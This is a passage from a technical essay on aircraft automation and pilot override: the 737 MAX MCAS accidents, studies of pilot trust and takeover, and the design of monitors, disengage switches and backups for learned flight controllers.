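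Air loads on the tail grow with the square of the indicated airspeed, so they double between 240 and 340 knots. The Ethiopian crew had left the engines at high thrust. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim was working again, which implies that someone had moved the switches back. MCAS then trimmed the nose down once more, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

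*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's investigation bureau (EAIB), focuses on Boeing. According to AeroInside's summary of the findings, Boeing had not given crews procedures for MCAS in training or in the operating manual, and had not answered safety questions from the airline.

US and French investigators who took part in the inquiry objected that the report neglected the crew's actions. According to AINonline (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held that proper use of the electric trim would have kept control column forces manageable throughout, even after the crew set the switches to cutout. According to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, France's BEA cited too little use of electric trim and a failure to reduce thrust, but also criticized the airline for distributing the new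 MCAS information only through an electronic system that could not check whether pilots had understood it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. To use the switch safely, the crew had to keep the speed down and trim the aircraft back towards balance before cutting out the motor. A pilot who remembered only "cut out the trim" would have missed the condition that made it work. The crew did not trim enough first, which is compatible with the Ethiopian finding that nobody had prepared them properly.

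### The pilots assumed in the certification

When Boeing assessed MCAS, it assumed that pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement, counter it with the control column, promptly trim away the forces and, if the movement continued, carry out the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Each step is plausible for a pilot facing one clear fault.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared these assumptions with the accidents while both investigations were still under way. The faulty sensor had also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, among other alerts, and each gave the crew a reason to do something other than watch the trim wheel. As Aerospace America recounts, Boeing had not tested how pilots responded to all these alerts together, and the NTSB found that the accident crews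 did not immediately perform the correct procedure when faced with the combination.

The NTSB also criticized the FAA, saying in a news release on the report that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including better methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the FAA expected.

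The earlier simulator experiments make this result less surprising. Participants at Delft typically needed about five seconds to report a sudden change, even when they had no other task. An airline crew has to notice the movement while it is surprised and several other warnings are active, then decide which warning to deal with first.

### Cues, diagnosis, switches and the aircraft left behind

| Flight | Cues | Diagnosis | Switch | Aircraft afterwards |
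|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15, 1967 | Warning lights, dampers dropping out, erratic control | The pilot abandoned automatic rocket control but probably forgot the MH-96 | Disengagement or fixed gain, not used | Less damping, and possibly still a spin |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Rising protection band, nose dropping | Engineers found the frozen sensors from the aircraft's data | Second air data unit, off after about 55 minutes | Easy to fly, without the protection |
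| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Stick shaker, airspeed warning, three nose-down trims | The crew saw the stabilizer moving and tested the switch | Trim cutout, used | Flyable with the hand wheel |
| Lion Air 610 | Similar alerts, repeated nose-down trims | Apparently not made | Trim cutout, not used | – |
| Ethiopian 302 | Similar alerts, repeated nose-down trims | Made in roughly 40 seconds | Trim cutout, used | Badly out of trim, with a wheel too heavy to turn |

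The outcomes depended on how much the aircraft's condition worsened while the crew decided what to do, not only on how quickly they diagnosed the problem. The Lufthansa crew took the longest and landed safely, while the Ethiopian crew identified the right switch within a minute but crashed. The Lufthansa captain could hold the Airbus steady with the stick, but on the Ethiopian 737 each uncorrected trim movement made the next one harder to overcome.

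The earlier decision rule assigns a correct disengagement no loss, or a small penalty for the transient. In Ethiopian 302 the penalty was enormous, because the switch stopped the unwanted function but left its accumulated effect in place. An adaptive controller usually has the opposite problem, since switching it off removes its learned correction at once. A pilot trained on one kind of system could therefore misjudge what will happen when the other is switched off.

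None of the crews had a cue showing which function was at fault. The Lufthansa engineers could at least recognise a sensor reading that had stopped changing. With an adaptive controller, engineers on the ground might have needed longer to reach a similar conclusion, because its weights are supposed to change and a strange value may be either a fault or a correct response to damage.

### Hindsight and missing cases

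An investigator knows how the flight ended and which of the many signals mattered. The crew saw the trim wheel move amid other alerts, on an aircraft whose trim wheel often moves by itself in normal flight, so the movement was less obvious to them than it seems in a report that leads up to it. Statements about what would have happened had the pilot acted differently are also calculations or judgements. Investigators can test the NTSB's conclusion about control forces on Ethiopian 302 in a simulator, but they could only infer that Adams forgot a switch, because he did not survive to confirm it.

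Accident reports also overrepresent the cases in which crews failed. Suppose an unwanted function appears on 200 flights, and crews switch it off in time on 190 of them. If investigators write reports on the ten crashes and only one of the other flights, crews will appear to have succeeded in one case out of eleven, when the true figure is 95 percent. The first Lion Air flight would probably be unknown outside the airline if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

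The selection of flights also creates a bias in the other direction. In all five, the crew would have done well to disable the function at some point, provided they did it correctly. Flights on which a protection correctly prevented a stall, or on which a pilot ignored a doubtful controller that was in fact working, rarely lead to a major investigation. A pilot who studied only these five could easily conclude that it is always safest to switch off a function that behaves strangely.

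## What pilots say about trust and taking over

Michael Adams died in the X-15 crash, so nobody could ask him why the adaptive controller stayed on. Test pilots who land safely can explain why they took over, and researchers have interviewed and surveyed other pilots about the automation they fly with. These accounts include the pilots' motives, which recordings of stick movements lack. But pilots usually give their accounts after the event, and none of the aircraft they describe is known to have had a learned controller.

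### A threshold that moves with the phase of flight

From 2021 to 2023, the Canadian company Ribbit tested a two-seat Challenger 2 light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. It was optionally piloted, meaning it could fly with or without a pilot aboard. A safety pilot in the cockpit could disengage the autonomous system and fly with stick and rudder, and a remote pilot could take over from a ground station.

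In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of data from these tests to study how trust changes during a flight among two test pilots and three test engineers. The seven authors, five of whom worked for Ribbit, withheld some technical details as proprietary and do not say whether any part of the system used machine learning.

Their model uses two values between 0 and 1, the person's trust in the system and a threshold, which is the trust the situation requires. The person leaves the system on while their trust is above the threshold and intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust. In an invented example, a pilot's trust stays at 0.8 throughout a flight, while the threshold is 0.3 during taxi, 0.7 at take-off and 0.85 just before touchdown. The pilot takes over for the landing, although the system has done nothing wrong.

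The earlier decision rule produces the same pattern if trust means the pilot's estimate of the chance that the controller is sound. Under that rule, the pilot should keep the controller on only while trust exceeds C2/(C1 + C2), where C1 is the harm from switching off a sound controller and C2 is the harm from keeping a faulty one on. C2 might be higher close to the ground. If C1 is 1 and C2 rises from 4 to 19, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

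In the Canadian tests, the threshold was very low during taxi, when the aircraft moved slowly and the crew had little to do. It rose steadily during the take-off roll, when the crew felt the acceleration and vibration while watching the speed, centreline, engine and remaining runway. Gusts raised it further. Cockpit video shows the test pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch, so the pilot would have lost little time finding it. The threshold fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure.

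Trust grew slowly during cruise. Wang and colleagues report that the system always gave a smoother ride and held the flight path more precisely than the test pilot did. They think experience with ordinary autopilots made the crew readier to trust the system from the start, but may also have made them expect more of it. The threshold rose fastest and peaked during landing, when the aircraft had to follow a precise path to the ground while losing energy.

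### Taking over from a system that works

Test pilots sometimes chose to taxi by hand when the day's test had nothing to do with taxiing. The system accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, and the pilots found it slow. The engineers thought it was working as designed.

Wang and colleagues represent this as impatience raising the threshold above the pilot's trust. That stretches the idea of trust a long way, since a pilot in a hurry may be quite sure that the system will reach the runway safely. In the decision rule, C1 is negative because taking over from a sound system saves the pilot time, so no amount of trust is enough to keep the system on. Counting disengagements alone would mix these cases with real doubts about safety and with the irritations that NASA's nuisance rating scale is meant to measure.

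Pilots could also be wrong to doubt the system's safety. Just after lift-off, the system had to switch from the control laws for the take-off roll to those for the climb. Any sudden nose-down motion then raised the pilot's stress and caused distrust, even if it was safe and stable. The reaction is understandable, because a pilot a few feet above the runway who waits to see whether the motion is harmless may have no room to recover if it isn't. A transition that an engineer has checked only for stability could therefore still make pilots disengage the system.

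The pilots also judged the same motion differently depending on who caused it. To measure how the aircraft responded, the team used frequency sweeps, in which the controls move back and forth faster and faster. The pilots accepted larger and quicker movements when they flew the sweeps themselves, even though they knew the system could control the sweeps more precisely and, with proper planning, stay within the aircraft's limits. The 747 pilots with the jammed rudder similarly complained about motion that their own inputs weren't causing.

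### What gets lost when pilots score trust afterwards

After the flights, the five participants from the Canadian crew watched cockpit video alongside the flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's motion, then estimated what their trust and thresholds had been. Nobody had asked them about trust while they were flying. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the tests for this purpose.

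Participants based their estimates partly on the number and timing of disengagements, which makes the model's central claim almost impossible to test. A participant who sees a disengagement on the video, and knows that people intervene when the threshold exceeds trust, will naturally draw the trust and threshold curves so that they cross at that moment. Researchers would need a trust score from before the takeover to find out whether low trust predicts it. The paper shows sample curves for each phase but does not give the total number of disengagements, so readers also can't check how often the model fitted.

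The participants also knew how each flight had ended. A pilot who has since learned that the nose-down motion was harmless may remember less alarm than he felt, or may exaggerate his alarm to make a better story. Video helps establish when an event happened, but it cannot show what the pilot expected to happen next.

The position of the hands is stronger evidence because the camera recorded it at the time. But it shows readiness to take over, not necessarily doubt about the system. Guarding the switch during take-off is a sensible habit even for a safety pilot who expects no trouble.

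### F-16 pilots and a system that takes the controls

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) reverses the usual roles by taking over from the pilot. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back. It is not a learned controller, because engineers fixed both the trigger and the manoeuvre before flight and neither changes with experience. Pilots' opinions of it are still relevant because they can turn it off, and they have a reason to if they find it annoying.

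Many pilots did not want the system at first. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots even though the system might save lives. Joseph Lyons, who led much of the Air Force's research on the subject, says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially disliked a system that took full control of their aircraft.

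For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. They found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to these pilots. The designers had ranked "do not impede" second, after "do no harm" and ahead of avoiding a collision.

To find out when pilots would consider a pull-up a nuisance, the team had them fly towards terrain and recover at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these flights, the team derived a margin of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a full-performance recovery would clear the ground.

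Earlier designs measured the margin in height instead of time. If the system acted whenever an aircraft came within 600 feet of the last safe height, an F-16 descending at 400 feet per second would use up that margin in 1.5 seconds. One descending at 100 feet per second would take 6 seconds, and its pilot would probably resent the interruption. Pilots told the interviewers that with a margin in time, the system did not act sooner than they would have themselves.

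False alarms matter so much partly because real emergencies are rare. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. If a pilot needed it once in 50,000 flights and it interrupted without cause once in 500 (both figures invented), there would be 100 needless interruptions for every save. Most pilots would experience the system only as a nuisance. The same would be true of a learned controller that helps after the aircraft is damaged but makes it twitch in ordinary flight.

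The test pilots also trusted the system more because it was reliable in trials and because they had trained to fly the same kind of pull-up. A pair of chevrons on the head-up display increased their trust too. The chevrons move together as the aircraft nears the trigger point and meet when the system acts, but pilots disagreed about whether they should be on by default. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report a worry that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how low they could safely go. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change the way they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it.

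Koltai's team asked the pilots to mark their first and latest trust on a graph against what they thought the system could do. The 11 who completed it had generally trusted the system too little at first and ended up trusting it almost as much as they thought it deserved. Like the Canadian curves, these graphs are reconstructions. Each pilot marked the starting point after years of good experience with the system, and may have placed it low to show how much their trust had grown. Koltai's team also warns of a positive bias, because the participants had helped to develop or test the system.

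Some pilots thought that the system would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues see this as a possible reason for leaving it off, and it has nothing to do with how well the system works. They also came across rumours that the system had failed on an aircraft that had in fact crashed without it. Some pilots believed they had flown with the system but had used a different one, and a questionnaire would record their opinions as based on experience with it.

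Later research studied squadron pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with operational F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. Pilots who found the system easier to use also tended to find it more useful, but the relationship was only medium-sized. This is plausible because the pilot doesn't have to do anything until the system acts. These larger samples avoid some of the test pilots' involvement in development, but questionnaire answers about acceptance don't show where pilots left the switch.

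### A European survey on AI in aviation

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) survey of 231 aviation professionals. The survey asked about eight hypothetical cases involving systems that mostly do not exist yet. It closed in January 2024, well over a year before EASA released the results. Respondents had to have some link to AI in their work. About 80 percent worked in technical areas of the industry and 17 percent for national authorities, but the published profile of respondents does not give the number of pilots.

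One case described an assistant trained to recognise approaches likely to end in a go-around, where the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. It would sound a warning and start the go-around itself, but the pilot could override it. Another case described an AI system that monitored a pilot's physiological data to measure workload. Respondents scored each case from 1 to 7.

| Average score | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance |
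|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 4.58 | 4.28 | 4.34 |
| Go-around assistant | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 |
| Workload monitoring | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 |

The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not the 3.5 that Berlenga uses, so overall trust was barely better than neutral. More people trusted the go-around assistant than would let it act, with 59 percent giving a positive answer on trust and 50 percent on acceptance. Thirty-four percent rejected it. For workload monitoring, acceptance was well above trust.

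Among people who rejected the go-around assistant, the most common type of remark, with 49 mentions, was a demand for human oversight, although the case already allowed the pilot to override the system. A right to override may not reassure a pilot who has to use it in the last few hundred feet, after the aircraft has begun to climb. Another 35 remarks concerned accountability. A pilot who expects to be blamed for the system's mistakes has a reason to take over even when a mistake is unlikely. One respondent predicted that the assistant would cause more go-arounds, because a pilot may sensibly continue an approach that is slightly outside one limit. The F-16 pilots raised the same objection to nuisance activations, though the respondents here were only imagining the system.

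### Where the accounts and the measurements disagree

Pilots tend to report less workload when they report more trust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which an unreliable drone increased fighter pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. The Canadian crew likewise linked the rising threshold at take-off to having more to watch. But when the same person reports both trust and workload, a general feeling that the flight went well can affect both answers.

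Agreement is weaker between pilots' reports and their behaviour. The US Army's forced handovers, for example, changed where aviators looked but did not significantly change their trust ratings. Stick movements can also mislead, since a pilot can watch closely while barely moving the stick. They would not have shown the extra concentration that one pilot of NASA's simulated rocket reported with adaptation on, and that effort might have made him want to switch adaptation off.

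Timing is the hardest thing for a pilot to report. At Delft, pilots' flying technique often changed before they could report it. If trust also shifts before people can report it, the Canadian pilots may have begun to guard against the system some seconds before the downturn in the curve they later drew.

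## How override is designed: monitors, switches, reversion and procedures

The Canadian test pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch, but how much a quick response helps depends on the design of the system. Engineers decide long before the flight what the switch disengages, which control law takes over, how smooth the transition is, and what the crew will see and hear. They also decide when software should act without waiting for the pilot.

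### An override from start to finish

Suppose an airliner is in a gentle turn, with a learned controller adding corrections to the ailerons. A fault makes the corrections grow, and the aircraft rolls faster than the pilot demanded. A monitor detects the fault before the pilot does.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The learned correction starts to grow |
| 2.0 | The error in roll rate reaches the monitor's threshold |
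| 2.1 | The next reading is also too high, so the monitor disengages the learned controller |
| 2.1 to 3.1 | The baseline controller starts from the current aileron position, and the learned correction fades out |
| 2.2 | A warning sounds, and the display changes to the baseline mode |
| 3.2 | The pilot starts to level the wings |
| 8 | The pilot reads the new mode aloud, and the other pilot confirms it |

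A pilot who noticed first could start the same sequence by pressing a button. Participants in the Delft experiment typically took about five seconds to report a sudden change, so the monitor would usually detect a fault this fast before the pilot did. The pilot is more likely to notice first when the fault grows slowly, or when the aircraft follows its reference model well but feels wrong.

### Limited authority and a trusted backup

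The simplest protection is to limit the learned controller's authority. If the controller can add no more than 5 degrees of aileron, a fault can't move the ailerons further than that, and the pilot can probably overpower it. But this also limits how much the controller can help. If a damaged wing needs 8 degrees of aileron to stay level, the pilot has to hold the other 3. The NF-15B's floating limiter eased this trade-off by letting slow corrections grow while restricting fast ones.

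In runtime assurance, simpler, trusted software monitors the learned controller as it flies the aircraft and switches to a backup if the controller misbehaves. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the industry standard for this method and say they were helping the standards body ASTM International revise it. They trace the idea to work around 2000 by Lui Sha and others, who used a simple, verifiable control law to protect a more capable one that engineers could not verify.

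In the standard's design, one trusted component checks the sensor data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch passes control to a "recovery function", which in a flight controller is usually the baseline controller. The components that guard the learned controller must be proven reliable to the level that its job requires, but the learned controller needs no special proof. If bad commands could cause the loss of the aircraft, engineers must develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to the strictest level. This arrangement lets them revise the learned controller later with much less recertification.

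The monitor can track the aircraft's motion or, like the floating limiter, the controller's commands. Commands give earlier warning of a fault, but a strong command may be the right response to damage. *SE032*, a set of recommendations on autopilot design, warns against monitors that disconnect an autopilot while it is properly correcting a deviation. Such disconnections are harder to avoid with an adaptive controller, because even one that is working properly produces large and unfamiliar commands just after damage.

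Nagarajan and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the range of conditions in which this protection applies. Every condition in which the learned controller may fly must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid using the learned controller in that condition.

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the aim as preventing any surprises that remain in the learned component from affecting safety. The surrounding design should do this, but it protects only in the cases it covers. A disengagement that meets the engineers' definition of safe can also still surprise the pilot.

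### Setting the monitor's threshold

A monitor that trips too readily switches off a working controller, while one that trips too late leaves the baseline controller to fly an aircraft already in trouble. Suppose a monitor measures the difference between the aircraft's roll rate and the reference model's ten times a second. In ordinary flight, the difference follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 degrees per second, and each reading is independent of the last. After a fault, the difference grows by 4 degrees per second every second. These numbers are illustrative.

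| Threshold (deg/s) | False trips | Time from fault to trip (s) | Unwanted bank by then (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 an hour | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2.3 an hour | 2.0 | 8 |
| 10 | One every 48 hours | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 | One every 14,000 hours | 3.0 | 18 |

Each step up in the table's thresholds delays a real trip by half a second and makes false trips roughly 40 to 300 times rarer. The monitor could instead require two high readings in a row, as in the sequence above. With the threshold at 8, that cuts false trips to one every 6,900 hours and delays a real trip by only a tenth of a second.

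This apparent advantage depends on the readings being independent. A gust that lasts half a second affects five readings, so the monitor would have to wait longer than the gusts it is meant to filter out. Large errors are also more common in turbulence and hard manoeuvres than a bell curve predicts, so designers would need flight data to set the threshold.

This monitor handles slow faults worse than fast ones. If the difference grows by 1 degree per second every second, it takes 8 seconds to reach the threshold of 8 degrees per second, and by then the aircraft has rolled 32 degrees too far. A second monitor on bank angle would catch this sooner. The revised ASTM standard allows several monitors, but Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer must set clear priorities between them so that the switch receives a single instruction.

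The monitor also needs a rule for when to restore the learned controller. If it did so as soon as the error fell below 8, the fault could start growing again, and control would pass back and forth, which engineers call chattering. A lower threshold for re-engagement reduces chattering. On a piloted aircraft it may be better to leave re-engagement to the pilot, because every change of controller alters how the aircraft responds to the stick.

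### Estimating the network's confidence

A tracking error can't show whether an adaptive controller is faulty or still learning. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a tool that estimates how reliable the output of the NF-15B's neural network is. The tool treats each of the network's weights as a range of plausible values and calculates how much the output would vary across those ranges.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, which it multiplies by an input of 10. If the weight is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the output is 5, give or take about 1 (two standard deviations). If damage raises the standard deviation to 0.3, the output is 5, give or take 6, so even the direction of the correction is in doubt.

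In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, the interval around the network's output was narrow until a canard failed. It widened sharply when the pilot's quick stick movements made the failure apparent, then became much narrower as the network learned. Displaying this interval could give a pilot a reason to wait a few seconds before switching off the network. The controller could also use the interval to slow learning when confidence is low, as the NF-15B's revised controller did.

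Using low confidence to trigger disengagement would be riskier, because the interval is widest just after damage, when the pilot may most need the correction. A narrow interval also doesn't prove that the aircraft is handling well. On the NF-15B, the roll network did not learn from the small errors during Pilot B's oscillation, so its estimates might have looked settled while he was struggling.

In the same paper's simulations of canard failures, the network reduced the initial lurch when the failure reversed the canards' movement, but made little difference when the failure increased their normal movement. The network also didn't change how the aircraft responded to the pilot's later stick inputs. A pilot could not tell from a confidence interval alone how much the network was helping, and therefore how much help would be lost by switching it off.

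### Switches and stick force

Autopilot rules contain the most detailed requirements for a disengage switch. The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the US rule for large airliners, requires each pilot to have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel or its equivalent. The FAA's guidance document *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) recommends that pilots be able to find the control by feel and press it without shifting their grip or moving the wheel. It also recommends that designers consider whether a pilot could still reach the control with the wheel turned a long way, as it may be if the controller is misbehaving.

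One switch may not be enough, because it can fail. Where the safety assessment calls for an alternative, the designers should consider whether it is independent of the main switch, whether both pilots can reach it and whether it could fail unnoticed before it is needed. The FAA accepts a bar on the mode panel or the trim switch on the yoke, but not circuit breakers. DARPA has not described any backup for the switch in VENOM's F-16s.

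An autopilot can also disengage when a pilot pushes hard against it, which helps a pilot who grabs the controls before remembering the disengage button. According to FAA guidance, a force of 25 pounds at the column or wheel has proved suitable on some aircraft for most of the flight, with higher forces for approach and landing. Bumping the column while climbing into the seat should not disengage the autopilot.

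Stick force works as a disengagement signal for a trained agent because the pilot is otherwise only watching. It makes little sense for an adaptive controller that the pilot flies through, since the pilot pushes and pulls on the stick all the time. A hard pull might mean "switch off" or "climb", so such a controller needs a separate button for disengagement.

A force just below the disengagement threshold can also be dangerous. If a pilot pushes on the column with 15 pounds of force and the automatic trim gradually counters it, the aircraft may jerk when the autopilot disengages. The FAA's guidance rules out such trimming if it would cause unacceptable motion at disengagement. An adaptive controller might also learn from this conflict between its commands and the pilot's. Designers could prevent this by freezing the controller's weights while the pilot is opposing it.

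Switching a learned controller back on should be harder than switching it off. The FAA wants an ordinary autopilot to engage with one switch action, but also wants the position, shape and stiffness of its controls to discourage accidental use. The AirSTAR model used one switch to arm a control law and another to engage it, which would suit a learned controller better. The NF-15B's 14 actions would probably be too many for a pilot who had switched off a helpful controller by mistake. Preventing re-engagement entirely could also be harmful, since the first Lion Air crew confirmed what was wrong by turning the electric trim back on.

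### Starting the baseline controller

When an idle baseline controller takes over, the aircraft can lurch if the controller's first command doesn't match the current position of the control surfaces. Many control laws include a stored term that builds up slowly to remove steady errors. Suppose the learned controller is holding the ailerons at 6 degrees when it disengages, and the baseline controller would command 2 degrees based on the current error alone. If the baseline controller's stored term starts at zero, the ailerons jump from 6 degrees to 2. If the computer instead sets the stored term to 4 degrees, the ailerons stay at 6, and the baseline controller adjusts them from there.

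This is ideal if the 6 degrees were correcting for damage. If they came from a fault, the baseline controller starts with the faulty command and takes time to remove it. Fading between the two controllers involves the same compromise. Halfway through a one-second fade, half of a faulty command is still reaching the ailerons. A designer could use a fast fade when the monitor detects a sudden runaway and a slow one when the pilot switches off the learned controller in steady flight.

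The US autopilot rule limits the transient that disengagement may cause. In normal conditions, it may be no more than "minor", meaning the crew can easily handle it. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be "significant". A significant transient may greatly reduce safety margins and could even injure people, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

If the aircraft still needs a correction, switching smoothly can only delay the effect of losing it. The FAA therefore asks for an alert before the handover, under the heading "bark before bite" in its guidance. Autopilots have worked normally at the limit of their authority for long periods without the crew knowing, for instance while holding up a wing made heavy by ice. If the autopilot then disengages, the aircraft can roll suddenly. An alert about the sustained aileron command gives the pilot time to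 take hold of the controls and disengage the autopilot deliberately.

The same alert would also work for an adaptive controller that is masking damage, as in the simulated airliner with a shifted stabilizer. A message that the controller was holding a large, steady elevator correction would have warned the pilot that switching it off would lower the nose. The 737 MAX cutout switches needed a different warning because they stopped the trim motor but left the stabilizer where it was.

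After disengagement, the crew has to know what is flying the aircraft. The rule requires a light and a sound distinct from every other cockpit warning, and the FAA suggests that the sound continue until the pilot silences it, for example with the quick disengagement button. The position of a selector switch does not count as indicating the mode, since it may show only what the pilot asked for. The FAA also acknowledges that crews under high workload can miss a change on the mode display. Reading the new mode aloud takes little effort and helps guard against this.

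### When the baseline controller cannot fly the aircraft

Runtime assurance depends on having a safe backup. Where there is a gap in coverage, the standard forbids the learned controller from operating, but a crew can't leave a condition such as a missing right aileron. If the baseline controller can't fly the damaged aircraft, a monitor that correctly detects a faulty learned controller may have nothing useful to switch to.

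Nagarajan and colleagues say that a monitor's decision should depend partly on whether the backups are available and working. The monitor could then choose the least bad backup. A robust linear controller like AirSTAR's would cover more cases than direct control, though not the most severe damage.

An override could also stop the learning but keep the correction, much as the X-15's pilots could fix the gains. A modern computer could store the weights every few seconds and restore a set from before the trouble began. This would help if the controller had adapted well and then drifted, but not if the aircraft had been damaged only a second earlier, because the stored weights would suit the undamaged aircraft.

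The earlier decision rule shows when such a compromise is worthwhile. Suppose that switching off a sound controller and keeping a faulty one would each do 10 units of harm, while freezing the weights does 3 either way because the aircraft handles imperfectly. If p is the probability of a fault, the expected harm is 10p from keeping the controller and 10(1 − p) from switching it off. Freezing is best when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. A pilot who can't tell a fault from damage would probably put p in that range.

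False trips are also much more serious on a damaged aircraft. The FAA's revised general flight-control rule, § 25.671 (FAA, 2024), requires an airliner to be able to continue flying and land after a control surface jams. Given such a jam, the combined probability of further failures that could prevent a safe landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

If only the learned controller could land the jammed aircraft, losing it would presumably count as such a failure. In the illustrative monitor, a threshold of 10 with single readings gives one false trip every 48 hours, so the chance of a false trip during a one-hour flight to an airport is about 2 percent, 20 times the limit. Requiring two consecutive readings above 8 would reduce that chance to about 1 in 7,000 if the readings were independent. A damaged aircraft would probably also produce larger errors than the ones used to set the threshold,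 so a monitor that rarely trips falsely in testing could do so far more often after damage, when the crew most needs the controller.

The revised § 25.671 also requires the aircraft to alert the crew when its primary controls are near the limit of their authority. In the El Al simulation, such an alert might have led the pilot who flew too slowly to add speed in time. Flying faster, turning less steeply or choosing a longer runway can help an aircraft near that limit more than changing the control law.

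### Sharing control

If switching off removes too much, the pilot and the controller could share the task instead. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two ways to organise this around the actuators' remaining capacity. For a surface command u with a limit of u_max, the remaining capacity is

1 − |u| / u_max

An elevator command of 2.4 units against a limit of 3 leaves a capacity of 0.2. When capacity reaches zero, the elevator can do no more in that direction.

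In the first arrangement, an autopilot with fixed gains flies until something fails. The pilot takes over when the remaining capacity starts changing unusually fast, meaning that its rate of change, after smoothing, is more than three standard deviations from that rate's average in normal flight. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried this on a laptop with a joystick. After a severe failure, a sound signaled when to take over, and Eraslan and colleagues varied its timing.

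| When the sound came | Tracking error | Increase in error around the failure |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, from the capacity trigger | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Never (autopilot alone, simulated) | 478 | – |

The results suggest that a takeover should not come too late, but they don't show that waiting for the trigger is better than acting at once, because the tracking errors for those two cases hardly differ. The last column compares the ten seconds before the failure with the ten seconds after it. With the late sound, the failing autopilot flew for more than six of the ten seconds after the failure, so the high figure largely reflects the autopilot's flying rather than a rough handover. With a milder failure and only three participants, the timing made no clear difference.

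The sound also signalled when to press the button, so participants did not have to decide this themselves. They pressed it about a second after the sound, which is a useful measure of how quickly a prepared person can respond. The experiment does not show whether a pilot could recognise the right moment from a display of remaining capacity.

In the second arrangement, an adaptive autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supervises it. When the autopilot asks for more than 75 percent of the elevator's limit, the computer reduces the command to

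(u + μL) / (1 + μ)

where L is that 75 percent and μ is a number that the pilot sets with a lever. In Eraslan and colleagues' simulated F-16, the limit was 3 and L was 2.25. If the autopilot asks for 4, a μ of 1 gives 3.125, which is still beyond the limit. A μ of 4 gives 2.6 and leaves some elevator in reserve. The reference model relaxes at the same time, so the aircraft attempts a gentler response that it has a better chance of achieving.

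Ten people from the first experiment supervised the autopilot through two failures, which left the actuators with 20 and then 15 percent of their normal effectiveness. Their settings scored 1.16 on a measure of remaining capacity with a target of 1. The adaptive autopilot alone scored 0.92, and it repeatedly hit the actuator limits after the second failure. Adding an estimate of the failure's severity made the aircraft track better and kept the actuators from hitting their limits.

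This result is encouraging for the controller but is weaker evidence for the value of the human. Software estimated the severity of each failure, with a fixed error, and displayed it as coloured lines on the screen. The participants had learned in training which setting suited each colour, so a short lookup table might have chosen μ as well as they did. One of the automatic alternatives also used a fixed μ of 50, while the participants could only choose values up to 20, so the comparison does not isolate the value of human judgement.

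Still, unlike an on-off switch, the design lets a pilot who distrusts the controller's large commands ask for gentler ones without losing the correction for the damage. But a pilot busy diagnosing a failure may not want another control to adjust, and Eraslan and colleagues did not measure workload. They describe the work as a first step and call for studies with more pilots in realistic simulators.

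### Takeover criteria, calls and practice

Test teams can make many takeover decisions on the ground. A takeover criterion should leave the pilot enough time to act on it. Suppose a test must stay within 45 degrees of bank, and a faulty controller could roll the aircraft at 15 degrees per second. The aircraft would roll 15 degrees in the one second the safety pilot needs to react, and another 7.5 degrees in the second it takes to stop the roll. The takeover criterion should therefore be 22.5 degrees, half the limit.

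If spotting the problem and calling the pilot took the control room another 1.5 seconds, the call would have to begin while the wings were still level. With these invented figures, the control room can't protect the aircraft from a fast roll. It is better placed to watch for slow signs, such as weights that keep drifting, and to end the test before the aircraft behaves strangely.

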